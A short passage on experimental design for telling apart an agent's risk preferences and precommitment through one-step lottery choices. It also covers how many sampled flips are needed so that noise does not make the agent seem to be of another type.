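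Two one-step choices can rule out these alternatives. An agent with the assumed preferences takes a 1/4 chance of $100, settled by one draw, over a sure $25, and a sure $50 over an even chance of $100. A risk-averse agent would take the sure $25, and a risk-loving agent would take the even chance of $100. If the agent is precommitted, the experimenter has to train it on the second choice as a separate problem, rather than start an existing policy from the point after heads.

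The experiment also needs many sampled flips, because after heads, flipping again scores only 3.9 higher than taking the sure $40. With 100 flips, the estimate of the flip's score has a standard error of about 2.9, so an agent could easily rank the two options wrongly and appear to be of another type. Using several hundred flips per estimate and repeating the training from different starting policies would help distinguish a real difference in type from noise or a local optimum.
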